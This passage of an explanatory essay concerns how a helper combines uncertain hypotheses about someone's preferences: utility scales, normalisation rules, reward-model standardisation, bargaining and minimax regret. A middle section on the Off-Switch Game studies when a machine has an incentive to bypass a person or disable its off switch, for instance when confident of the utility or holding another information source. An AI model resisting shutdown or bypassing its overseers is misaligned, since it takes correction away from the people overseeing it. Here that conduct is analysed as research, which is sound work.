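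The patient's answers concern gambles that would decide which tastes she has, and nobody can play such gambles. Houlding accepts this difficulty, and also notes that a person who could evaluate every combination this way would hardly be uncertain about her preferences. An observer who has only a record of another agent's choices doesn't have such answers.

### How evidence changes loudness

Once the helper has settled on scales, learning about the agent is straightforward. After evidence e, the new loudness of a hypothesis is proportional to P(h | e) × s_h. By Bayes' rule, P(h | e) is proportional to P(e | h) × P(h). The new loudness is therefore proportional to P(e | h) × P(h) × s_h, and since P(h) × s_h is proportional to the old loudness,

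L(h | e) = P(e | h) × L(h) / Σ P(e | h′) × L(h′).

This is Bayes' rule with loudness in place of probability. Suppose the multiplier is 3 and a colleague remembers something about the client that is three times as likely under hypothesis 1 as under hypothesis 2. The probability of hypothesis 2 falls from 0.3 to 0.125, its loudness falls from 0.56 to 0.30, and the best trip changes from c to a.

The rule requires that P(e | h) doesn't depend on which utility function represents h. This holds for error-free choices and for facts such as the colleague's memory. It fails if the helper applies the softmax rule with the same β to every hypothesis, because the scale then affects the likelihood as well as the average. The helper must also keep the same scales throughout. If a travel agent rescaled each function to run from 0 to 1 over the trips still available, the weight of each function in the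 average would change every time a trip sold out, even though the agent had learned nothing about the client.

### Asking before acting

Fallenstein and Stiennon compare uncertainty about one agent's preferences with the problem of combining many people's preferences. The mathematics is similar, but a helper who is uncertain about one agent's preferences can often ask the agent, whereas no one can discover whose preferences are right when people disagree.

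If the answer is free and reveals the agent's preferences completely, asking never does harm, whatever the scales. A helper who knows that hypothesis h is true can choose the best option under h, which is at least as good under h as any option chosen in ignorance. Because this holds for every hypothesis, it also holds for the weighted average:

Σ L(h) × max N_h(x) ≥ max Σ L(h) × N_h(x),

where both maxima are over the options x.

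When asking reduces utility, the scale can determine whether asking is worthwhile. Suppose the travel agent can reach the client, but the delay will reduce utility by 0.32 of its range under either hypothesis. After asking, the travel agent books the client's favourite trip, which is then worth 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. The table compares this with booking at once. All values are on the normalised scale, weighted by loudness.

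| Multiplier for hypothesis 2 | Loudness of hypothesis 2 | Best trip without asking | Value without asking | Value after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | a | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.56 | c | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 | b | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Asking a question before booking is worthwhile for multipliers between about 1.1 and 5, where neither hypothesis dominates the decision. Of the three multipliers, only 3 is in that range. Travel agents who use the other two will book without asking, and they will book different trips.

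Most answers reveal only part of what the agent wants, but the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that even partial information, if free, is never expected to make a decision worse. As Neth (2025) explains in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, and that learning changes neither the available options nor the utilities. For a helper, leaving the utilities unchanged includes keeping the scales fixed. A travel agent who uses a multiplier of 3 but expects to switch to 1 after the phone call would have a reason not to make the call.

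Neth argues that machines may not meet the other conditions. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid information because it could be misleading, and so may an agent whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated agent should give some probability to updating wrongly. Neth shows in other work that free information can then be worth refusing. These arguments show that a machine is not guaranteed to be willing to learn, but they don't show that a typical machine would refuse.

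*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that even relevant information may barely improve a decision. A helper can skip any question whose burden outweighs its benefit. But the method of Chajewska and colleagues judges questions one at a time, which can be a mistake. Suppose a client will enjoy a mountain trip (utility 1) only if she likes both walking and cold weather, and will otherwise hate it (utility 0). A city trip has a utility of 0.5 either way. She has a probability of one half of liking each, independently of the other. Asking only about walking is worthless, because even after a "yes" the mountain trip has an expected utility of 0.5, the same as the city trip. Asking both questions raises the expected utility from 0.5 to 0.625.

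People can also learn about their own preferences by trying things, which makes an unfamiliar option worth more than its expected utility. Houlding argues that expected learning affects someone's first decision only if that decision influences what she learns. Someone who will get a free banana tomorrow, for example, has no reason to buy one today just to find out whether she likes it. This corrects an earlier claim by Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot, who introduced the theory of adaptive utility, that someone who expects to learn more about her tastes should change her first decision even if she will learn the same thing whatever she does.

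### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the value of asking to a problem in AI safety. A machine with a fixed goal can usually achieve more of it by continuing to run, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. In the game, the machine instead tries to maximise a person's utility and is uncertain what that utility is. It has three possible moves:

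- It can act at once, bypassing the person. This gives the person a utility of U, which the machine doesn't know.
- It can switch itself off, which gives a utility of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it or switches the machine off.

A rational person who knows U allows the action only if U is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth the expected value of max(U, 0), while the better of the other two moves is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less than that, and it is worth more if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Neth illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an assistant program considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The program assigns U a uniform distribution from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10. If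 the program asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the average utility when she does is 30, so asking is worth 18.

The unit of utility matters here too. There are only two outcomes, the hotel and no hotel, so Alice either prefers one or is indifferent, and her preferences don't determine the size of any difference in utility. The range from −40 to 60 makes sense only if some third thing, such as money, provides a common scale for the hypotheses. Setting the utility of switching off to 0 changes nothing, because only differences in utility matter. The theorem also holds under any change of scale, since a rational person's answer depends only on whether U is positive.

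Once the person can make mistakes, the scale affects the machine's decision. Suppose the action has a utility of 1 with probability 0.7 and of −k with probability 0.3, and the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The expected utility is 0.7 − 0.3k for acting and 0.63 − 0.03k for waiting. The machine should act at once if k is below 0.26, wait if k is between 0.26 and 21, and switch itself off without asking if k is above 21. With only two outcomes, all these values of k represent the same two hypotheses about what the person prefers.

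Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a person whose mistakes follow the softmax rule. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the best other move is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action with utility U, and π′(U) is its slope. A correction occurs when the person overrules what the machine would have done without asking. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the person's answers follow U. The second is the machine's expected loss if the person pressed the switch at random. With μ = 1 and a sensitivity of 1, the advantage is about −0.12 when σ is 1 and 0.21 when σ is 2, so the machine waits only when σ is 2.

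If the machine is certain of U, any chance that the human will make a mistake makes waiting the worse choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think this is always bad. For example, they say an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making machines more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In their simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched a correct Bayesian update. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

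Neth points out that the machine might also misunderstand the answer. Suppose the assistant program assigns equal probability to every value of U from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a rational Alice is worth 40.5. A 1.3% chance of hearing "yes" as "no", or the reverse, is enough to make booking at once better. With the earlier range, from −40 to 60, asking remains better until the chance of mishearing reaches 31%. The guarantee is weakest when the machine is confident that its plan is good, which is also when a wrongly confident machine would most need correction.

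The game assumes that the person knows at least as much about the action as the machine does. If the program has information about the hotel that it cannot give Alice, she may refuse because she lacks that information, not because of her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person's answer is the machine's only source of information in the game. If the machine had another source, it might disable its off switch, use that source to learn what the person wants, and then decide.

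In the original game, the machine's belief about U is given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, derive it from the person's choices. In their example, a cook compares risottos with different amounts of butter. The machine starts with a prior over smooth utility functions, updates it on the cook's comparisons, and then decides whether to make a new recipe, ask first or do nothing. As in the original game, the machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is still uncertain about the cook's utility. The cook gains nothing by lying about her tastes. But comparisons between sure outcomes show only the order of her preferences, as Benavoli and colleagues note. The machine's estimate of how much better or worse the new recipe will be therefore depends partly on its prior.

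They also consider a person who has several utility functions at once. Suppose the travel agent's two hypotheses are both true of the client, who values the trips in two ways and has no rate of exchange between them. One rule that Benavoli and colleagues discuss drops an option only if some other option beats it on every utility function, which leaves a, b and c. Another keeps only the options that are best on at least one function, which leaves a and b. Asking the client which hypothesis is true would not help, because neither is the whole truth. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that people's preferences are often incomplete in this way, and that a machine assisting them has to represent the incompleteness explicitly. Such a machine avoids choosing a scale that the client doesn't have, but it may be left with several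 options and no way to decide between them.

### Combining learned reward models

Developers of language models face the problem of scale when they combine reward models. A reward model is a program that scores answers, and developers fit it to people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The usual method assumes the softmax rule for two options, known in this field as the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, only differences between scores matter, so each model's zero is arbitrary. If people compare only answers to the same prompt, the zero can even differ between prompts.

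The method also sets β to 1, so the scores are in units of noise. Suppose two groups of people have the same preferences, but one group picks the better of two answers 90% of the time and the other, less careful group picks it 75% of the time. The two answers' scores will differ by 2.2 in a reward model fitted to the first group and by 1.1 in one fitted to the second. A developer who averages the raw scores gives the first model twice the influence.

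*DARC* (2026) describes a method for choosing among several candidate answers to a prompt when reward models may disagree. Because the models' scores can differ in both zero and unit, the method standardises them before combining them. It collects repeated scores for every candidate from one reward model, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

standardised score = (score − mean) / standard deviation.

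It then does the same for each of the other reward models, and repeats the calculation for every new prompt. Any constant added to a model's scores cancels out, as does any positive multiplier.

Standardising rescales each reward model's scores separately for each prompt. If a model gives all the candidates nearly equal scores, this stretches its small differences until they count as much as another model's large ones. The standard deviation also includes the variation between repeated scores for the same answer, so a reward model with erratic scores has less influence.

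The set of candidates also affects the unit. Suppose one reward model gives answers x and y scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. If the developer standardises each model's scores across the candidates and then averages the two models' scores for each answer, x and y tie when they are the only candidates. Now add a third answer, z, which gets 0.5 from the first model and −9 from the second. The −9 raises the second model's standard deviation to 5.5 and reduces its standardised gap between x and y to 0.18, while the first model's gap is 2, so x wins. If the models' scores for z are swapped, y wins. Neither model ranks z first in either case.

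## Rules for setting the units

In the example of the three answers, z changed the developer's decision because the list of candidates determined the unit. Many rules for comparing utility functions work this way. They measure how much each function varies across the options, then rescale the functions so that this measure is the same for all of them. The zero still has no effect on the decision. If S(u) is the measure of variation, the helper picks the option x with the largest value of

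Σ P(h) × EU_h(x) / S(u_h).

### Four rules and a trip nobody would book

Four common rules use different measures:

- Equal range, or min–max, uses the gap between the best and worst options: S(u) = max u − min u. The most that can be at stake is then the same under every hypothesis.
- Mean–max uses the gap between the best option and the average: S(u) = max u − mean u. A helper who chose at random would get the average, so this gap is what there is to gain by choosing well.
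- Equal variance uses the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of (u − mean u)². Every option affects it, including those in the middle.
- A yardstick uses the gap between two fixed outcomes, such as having an extra $100 to spend and not having it. The idea is that some things matter equally to the agent whatever else it wants.

Stuart Armstrong interprets several of these rules as prices in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*. The range is what someone would pay to make a decision themselves instead of leaving it to an enemy who would choose the worst option. The mean–max gap is what they would pay to avoid leaving it to chance. Equal variance has no such interpretation, because it depends on squared utilities.

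The earlier travel agent had to choose between trips a, b and c. Under hypothesis 1, which has a probability of 0.7, their utilities are 1, 0 and 0.6. Under hypothesis 2, which has a probability of 0.3, they are 0, 1 and 0.7. Suppose there is also a trip d, with a utility of −4 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2. The table shows how much each rule multiplies the utilities of hypothesis 2 relative to those of hypothesis 1, and which trip is then best. As before, a is best when the multiplier is below 1.33, c when it is between 1.33 and 4.67, and b when it is above 4.67.

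| Rule | Without d | With d | With d listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1.00, trip a | 5.00, trip b | 5.00, trip b |
| Mean–max | 1.08, trip a | 2.78, trip c | 3.45, trip c |
| Equal variance | 0.98, trip a | 4.55, trip c | 5.25, trip b |
| Yardstick with the same value in both functions as written | 1.00, trip a | 1.00, trip a | 1.00, trip a |

Nobody would book d, because it is worse than b and c under both hypotheses and never better than a. But including it increases the range of hypothesis 1 from 1 to 5, so the equal-range rule shrinks the differences between the other three trips under that hypothesis to a fifth of their former size. The other two statistical rules also shrink them. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024), the economist Kenneth Arrow objected to the equal-range rule for this reason in 1951, calling it "extremely unsatisfactory".

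Many other rules are possible. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that one could just as well set the worst option at 0 and make the utilities add up to 1. This would multiply hypothesis 2 by 8 when d is on the list. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, reports that the standard assumption in computational social choice, a field that studies voting and the division of goods, is that each person's utilities add up to 1.

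### Duplicates, irrelevant details and extremes

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about people who are uncertain between moral theories, Armstrong tests the statistical rules, partly by checking whether a duplicate option changes the units. If two companies sell trip d and the travel agent lists it twice, the equal-variance rule switches from c to b. Mean–max would also switch to b, but only after d appeared more than 14 times. The range depends only on the best and worst options, so duplicates never affect it. The travel agent could protect the other rules by giving each distinct option a probability and splitting it among any duplicates, but would then have to choose the probabilities.

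Another test is whether irrelevant details change the units. Suppose the client will be free either in summer or in winter, with equal probability, and the travel agent will then choose between two trips. Under hypothesis 1 the choice matters only in summer, and under hypothesis 2 it matters only in winter, by the same amount. All three statistical rules give the hypotheses equal units.

Now suppose the winter brochure may be red or blue, and the travel agent counts plans that depend on its colour as separate plans. Under hypothesis 2, the best, worst and average plans keep the same values. But half the plans now choose the right winter trip for one colour and the wrong one for the other, which halves the variance. The equal-variance rule therefore multiplies hypothesis 2 by √2, or about 1.4, even though the colour is irrelevant. Armstrong considers this a serious flaw, since nobody could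 list every irrelevant detail.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who worked on these rules with Armstrong, instead suggest averaging the variances within each decision that might arise, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They weight each variance by the decision's probability. This removes the problem in the brochure example, because two winter decisions, each with a probability of 25%, together contribute as much as one with a probability of 50%.

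Equal range passes both of Armstrong's tests, but it is the most sensitive to extremes. A commenter on the post says the rule lets remote possibilities determine behaviour, and proposes giving $1 the same value under every theory. Armstrong replies that the value of a dollar reflects only small changes from the current situation, whereas the range reflects everything at stake. The range covers only the expected utilities of policies the agent could follow, not every imaginable outcome. The commenter answers that most real decisions are about small changes.

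Setting the units by dollars gives a very large weight to any hypothesis under which money hardly matters. If $100 is worth 0.1 units of utility under hypothesis 1 and 0.001 under hypothesis 2, the rule multiplies hypothesis 2's utilities by 100 relative to hypothesis 1's. The reader suggests using a small share of everything a person owns instead of money alone.

The same reader later noticed that the rule has a worse problem when the helper's own spending changes the value of a dollar. Suppose the travel agent has $100 to spend on the client's day out. Under hypothesis 1 her utility is the logarithm of the amount spent on museums, and under hypothesis 2 the logarithm of the amount spent on restaurants. If the travel agent starts with $50 for each and sets the units so that one more dollar has the same value under both hypotheses, the best plan is $70 for museums. An extra dollar for museums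 now adds less, so resetting the units increases the scale of hypothesis 1, and the best plan becomes $84. After another reset it is $93, and eventually restaurants get nothing. The reader still thought the rule reasonable for learning a person's values, though not for uncertainty about morality. The travel agent can avoid the loop by setting the units from the value of a dollar the client spends herself, before the travel agent changes anything.

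### Leaving out options that nobody would choose

A simple remedy for trip d is to ignore it when setting the units. Gonczarowski and Segev measure each person's range only over undominated options. An option is dominated if some other option or lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. They want to measure how far an option falls short of the best one for a group, and they prove that only this normalisation satisfies their six axioms. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives a weighted equal-range rule from different axioms. A helper could use the hypotheses' probabilities as the weights.

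If the travel agent measures the range only over undominated trips, both ranges are 1 with or without d, and a is the best trip. But an undominated option can have the same effect as d. Suppose the list includes a trip e with utilities of −4 and 1.01. It is undominated because it is the best trip under hypothesis 2, though only by a tiny margin. Including it raises the multiplier to 4.95, so the travel agent books b, although e would be a terrible choice overall. Gonczarowski and Segev's axioms allow this, because they require the choice to stay the same after an option is removed only if the removal leaves everyone's best and worst undominated levels unchanged. Trip e is also arguably relevant, since a travel agent certain of hypothesis 2 would book it.

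In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong changes the mean–max rule by replacing the random option in the comparison with an imagined lottery, in which the helper picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and follows that hypothesis's best option. In the example, the lottery gives a 70% chance of a and a 30% chance of b. The best trip beats it by 0.3 under hypothesis 1 and by 0.7 under hypothesis 2, so the multiplier is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and a is the best trip. Neither d nor duplicates affect the result.

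However, this rule counts probability twice. Hypothesis 1 is more probable, so the random choice is usually good under it, which makes the gap small and the rescaled utilities large. The helper then multiplies these large utilities by the higher probability. Here the rule has the same effect as changing the probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.84 and 0.16. Armstrong considered some fixes but found that, with them, small changes in the probabilities or utilities could make the units jump.

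### The argument for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by a principle of equal say: moral theories that a person considers equally probable should have equal influence on their decisions. They first argue against the older rules with examples. Suppose one theory assigns 1 to 99 options and 0 to one option, and another assigns 0 to 99 options and 1 to one option. The theories are mirror images, so neither seems to deserve more influence. But the gap between the best option and the average is 0.01 under the first and 0.99 under the second, so mean–max gives the first theory a multiplier 99 times as large.

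Their example against equal range is Sophie, who could lie to a murderer to save her family. She gives 1% probability to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. The first theory only sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, so the difference between lying and not lying covers its whole range, whereas saving a family covers a minute part of the utilitarian range. Under equal range, Sophie should not lie, even if she gave the first theory a probability of only 0.000001%.

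Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then give two mathematical arguments. The first measures a theory's say by its distance from having no opinion. A function that gives all the options the same utility has no influence on a decision. If we treat the utilities of n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, the nearest such function gives every option the mean utility, and its distance from the point is

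√Σ(u(x) − mean u)².

This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories with equal variance are equally far from indifference between all options. For the four trips, the distances are 3.99 under hypothesis 1 and 0.88 under hypothesis 2, which gives the multiplier of 4.55. But the argument depends on how one measures distance. If the distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports equalizing the range instead.

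The second argument uses voting power. Suppose someone who is otherwise ignorant becomes slightly more confident in one theory. The chance that this reverses the ranking of two options is proportional to the utility gap between them, and so is the benefit of the reversal according to the theory. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the square of the gap. Averaging the squared gaps over all pairs of options gives twice the variance, so the theories benefit equally only if their variances are equal. Counting only the chance of changing the decision would instead support equalising the average gap. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer equal variance because they think the most natural form of each argument supports it.

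The equal-variance rule can give a theory a lot of influence when a rare extreme option is available. Suppose one theory assigns 0 to half of 100 options and 1 to the other half, while a second assigns 0.5 to 98 options, 0 to one and 1 to one. After rescaling, the second theory's range is seven times as large as the first's. In a choice between the second theory's two extremes, that theory can determine the result against the first even if its probability is only one eighth.

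Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also argue against resetting the units for each decision. Suppose a client prefers z to y to x with probability 0.4, x to z to y with probability 0.3, and y to x to z with probability 0.3. When there are only two options, every statistical rule makes the difference in utility between them the same size under each hypothesis, so the travel agent picks the one the client more probably prefers. The agent would then choose y over x, z over y, and x over z, which is a cycle. Setting the units once, using all the decisions that might come up, removes the cycle, though it may be hard to know what those decisions are.

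### Whether hypotheses about one agent deserve equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. This objection applies at least as strongly to hypotheses about a client's preferences. The client is the only person whose interests are at stake, and she has no reason to want equal influence for preferences she may not have.

Suppose a cook thinks there is a 70% chance that a guest slightly prefers a dish with nuts and a 30% chance that the guest is seriously allergic to them. If the cook considers only the two dishes on the menu, one with nuts and one without, every statistical rule makes the utility gap between the dishes the same size under both hypotheses, so the cook serves the dish with nuts because the slight preference is more probable.

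Setting the units over all the decisions the guest might face gives a better answer. Some of those decisions involve serious illness, which the guest wants to avoid under either hypothesis. Compared with how much the guest wants to avoid illness, the gap between the dishes is tiny if the guest merely likes nuts and large if the guest is allergic. The cook could get the same result by measuring the gap directly against illness under each hypothesis. Hypotheses about one person often match on such outcomes, whereas moral theories may have little in common. The remaining assumption is that serious illness is equally bad for the guest under both hypotheses.

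The best argument for equal say in this setting is that it protects the agent from improbable hypotheses with enormous stakes. With a dollar yardstick, a one-in-a-million hypothesis can determine the decision if its utilities are large enough. Under equal range, a hypothesis can never add more than its probability to the difference in expected utility between two options. This supports equal range as a precaution, but it doesn't show that the agent's preferences are equally strong under every hypothesis.

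### Units from the agent's own behaviour

The agent's mistakes could also set the unit. Under the softmax rule, choices reveal the product of the sensitivity β and the scale of utility, so an observer could set β to 1 under every hypothesis and use the resulting utilities in the average. Suppose the client takes a window seat over an aisle seat 73% of the time, which means log-odds of 1. If the difference between the seats is 0.1 under hypothesis 1 and 0.2 under hypothesis 2, the observer multiplies the first function by 10 and the second by 5, so that the seats differ by 1 under both. Hypothesis 2 then has a multiplier of 0.5 relative to hypothesis 1, and the best trip is a.

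People usually choose more consistently when they care more, which is one reason to use this unit. But they also do so when they are rested or when the options are easy to compare. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) has an example in which 90% of one group and 30% of a second prefer a to b. Adding up the utilities favours a if all preferences are equally strong, and b if the second group's are three times as strong. The choices would be the same either way, so the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each group.

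Noise may be a better unit for one client than for two groups, because she makes all her choices with the same habits and attention. The observer must still assume that she would be equally error-prone whatever her preferences. If she makes no mistakes, this method provides no unit.

The travel agent could also ask the client which mistake would be worse, booking b if she fits hypothesis 1 or booking a if she fits hypothesis 2. Suppose she would be indifferent between a and b if hypothesis 1 had a probability of 70%. Then 0.7 × 1 = 0.3 × k, so the multiplier k is 2.33 and the best trip is c. With n hypotheses, n − 1 such answers set all the units.

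The question makes most sense for a client who doesn't yet know what she would enjoy, like Houlding's patient. Her answer can then express a real preference about how to handle her own uncertainty. A client who already knows her preferences could simply say which trip she wants.

If the answer is uncertain, the original problem returns. If the multiplier for hypothesis 2 is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, its average is 1.25, which favours hypothesis 2. If the travel agent instead multiplies hypothesis 1, the possible values are 2 and 0.5, and the average is again 1.25, which now favours hypothesis 1. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, but the client's preferences don't require the travel agent to use it.

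### Minimising the largest regret

The helper might hope to avoid the problem by not adding utilities across hypotheses. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, use minimax regret, the same idea as Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case method. The regret of choosing x is the most utility the agent could lose compared with the best option, under any utility function that is still possible:

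regret(x) = max [u(x′) − u(x)], over all functions u and options x′.

The helper picks the option with the smallest regret. With the utilities as written, the regrets of a, b, c and d are 1, 1, 0.4 and 5, so c is best. If the travel agent multiplies the utilities under hypothesis 2 by 5, as the equal-range rule does when d is on the list, the regrets of a, b and c become 5, 1 and 1.5, and b is best. The helper needs a common unit to compare losses across hypotheses, even without adding them up. Braziunas and Boutilier set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. This relies on extremum equivalence, a condition the travel agent's hypotheses don't meet.

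Minimax regret also ignores the probabilities. With a multiplier of 5, the travel agent would book b even if hypothesis 1 had a probability of 99%. The method is therefore more suitable when the helper has no credible probabilities. If the smallest regret is too large, Braziunas and Boutilier ask users to compare outcomes with gambles until it is small enough.

### Bargaining between imaginary clients

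Another approach is to imagine one client for each hypothesis and ask what deal they would make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply this idea to moral theories. They use a weighted version of a solution by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the option or lottery with the largest value of

Π (EU_h(x) − D_h)^P(h),

where D_h is the expected utility under hypothesis h if there is no deal. If we multiply one utility function by 10, every option's product changes by the same factor, so the best option stays the same. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) makes the same contrast with a sum, which needs a separate normalisation, usually equal variance. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromises between agents with different values, argues for bargaining over normalised sums.

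The helper no longer needs a unit, but it has to decide what would happen without a deal. The table shows how the solution for the four trips depends on that decision.

| Without a deal, each imaginary client gets | Solution |
|---|---|
| The worst of all four trips | b with probability 2/3, c with probability 1/3 |
| The worst undominated trip | a with probability 1/4, c with probability 3/4 |
| A 70% chance of a and a 30% chance of b | a with probability 0.475, c with probability 0.525 |

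In the first row, trip d has the same kind of influence as under the equal-range rule. Removing trip d would not change the other two rows.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a more serious problem. The solution depends on whether one considers decisions separately or together. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to homeless people or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between two moral theories. The donation matters more under one, and the killing matters more under the other. If she bargains over each decision separately, the solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 under both theories. If she bargains over both together, she can let two die and donate to reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 out of a possible 10 under both. Nobody can consider all their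 decisions together, so a usable rule should give similar answers either way. A sum with fixed units does this when the decisions don't affect each other's value.

It is also unclear why a helper should compromise between two imaginary clients when only one of them exists. One possible reason is insurance. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the average logarithm of the gain over D_h, so the helper gives up some expected gain to avoid doing badly under any hypothesis. But the client may not want this insurance, and the rule can give odd results. For example, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that if utility is proportional to money, the rule is indifferent between splitting a donation between two causes and giving it all to one of them at random. They doubt that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy with the lottery. They tentatively conclude that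 bargaining is worse than at least one way of maximising expected value.

### Acting only when the hypotheses agree

The most cautious approach is to act only if the action is an improvement under every hypothesis. This requires neither units nor probabilities. If the client has a booking for d, the travel agent can change it to b or c. If the booking is for a, b or c, the travel agent leaves it alone, because no other trip is better under both hypotheses.

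This approach fits a client who really does value the trips in two ways and has no rate of exchange between them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models such a person, when an observer forces her to choose, as averaging the two utility functions with weights that vary from one choice to the next. Suppose the first function's weight has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The client prefers a to b whenever this weight is above 0.5, so she picks a about 84% of the time. An observer who assumes she has a single utility function would see her changes of mind as mistakes.

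This matters in the off-switch game, where a machine that is certain of a person's utility function doesn't wait for her answer if it thinks she makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend letting people say they cannot compare two options. If the person makes no mistakes and the machine compares options on each utility function separately, no other move is better than deferring to her.

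The observer can also test whether the client makes mistakes or has two sets of values. Suppose the travel agent offers her a choice between c and a version of c worth 0.01 less under both functions. If her weights vary, she will always choose c, because it is better whatever the weights. If she instead has a single utility function and chooses with enough noise to explain her choices between a and b, she will choose the worse version almost half the time.

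The main objection to acting only on agreement is that the helper will rarely act. Benavoli and colleagues accept that when the options are incomparable, the machine remains undecided and takes no action. If ten hypotheses ranked two options independently, they would all agree only once in 512 cases, but hypotheses that fit the same choices are not independent. In the earlier holiday example, a single choice made every remaining hypothesis rank the mountains above a 40% chance of the sea.

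Doing nothing can also be bad for the client. If the client has no booking and would hate to stay at home, any of a, b and c may be better than waiting for agreement on which is best. The travel agent could relax the rule and book any undominated trip. But the agent might then exchange c for b, and later exchange b for a trip slightly worse than c under both hypotheses. The agent can prevent this by remembering the trips already given up and never booking a trip that is worse than one of them under both hypotheses. The choice between a, b and c would still be arbitrary.
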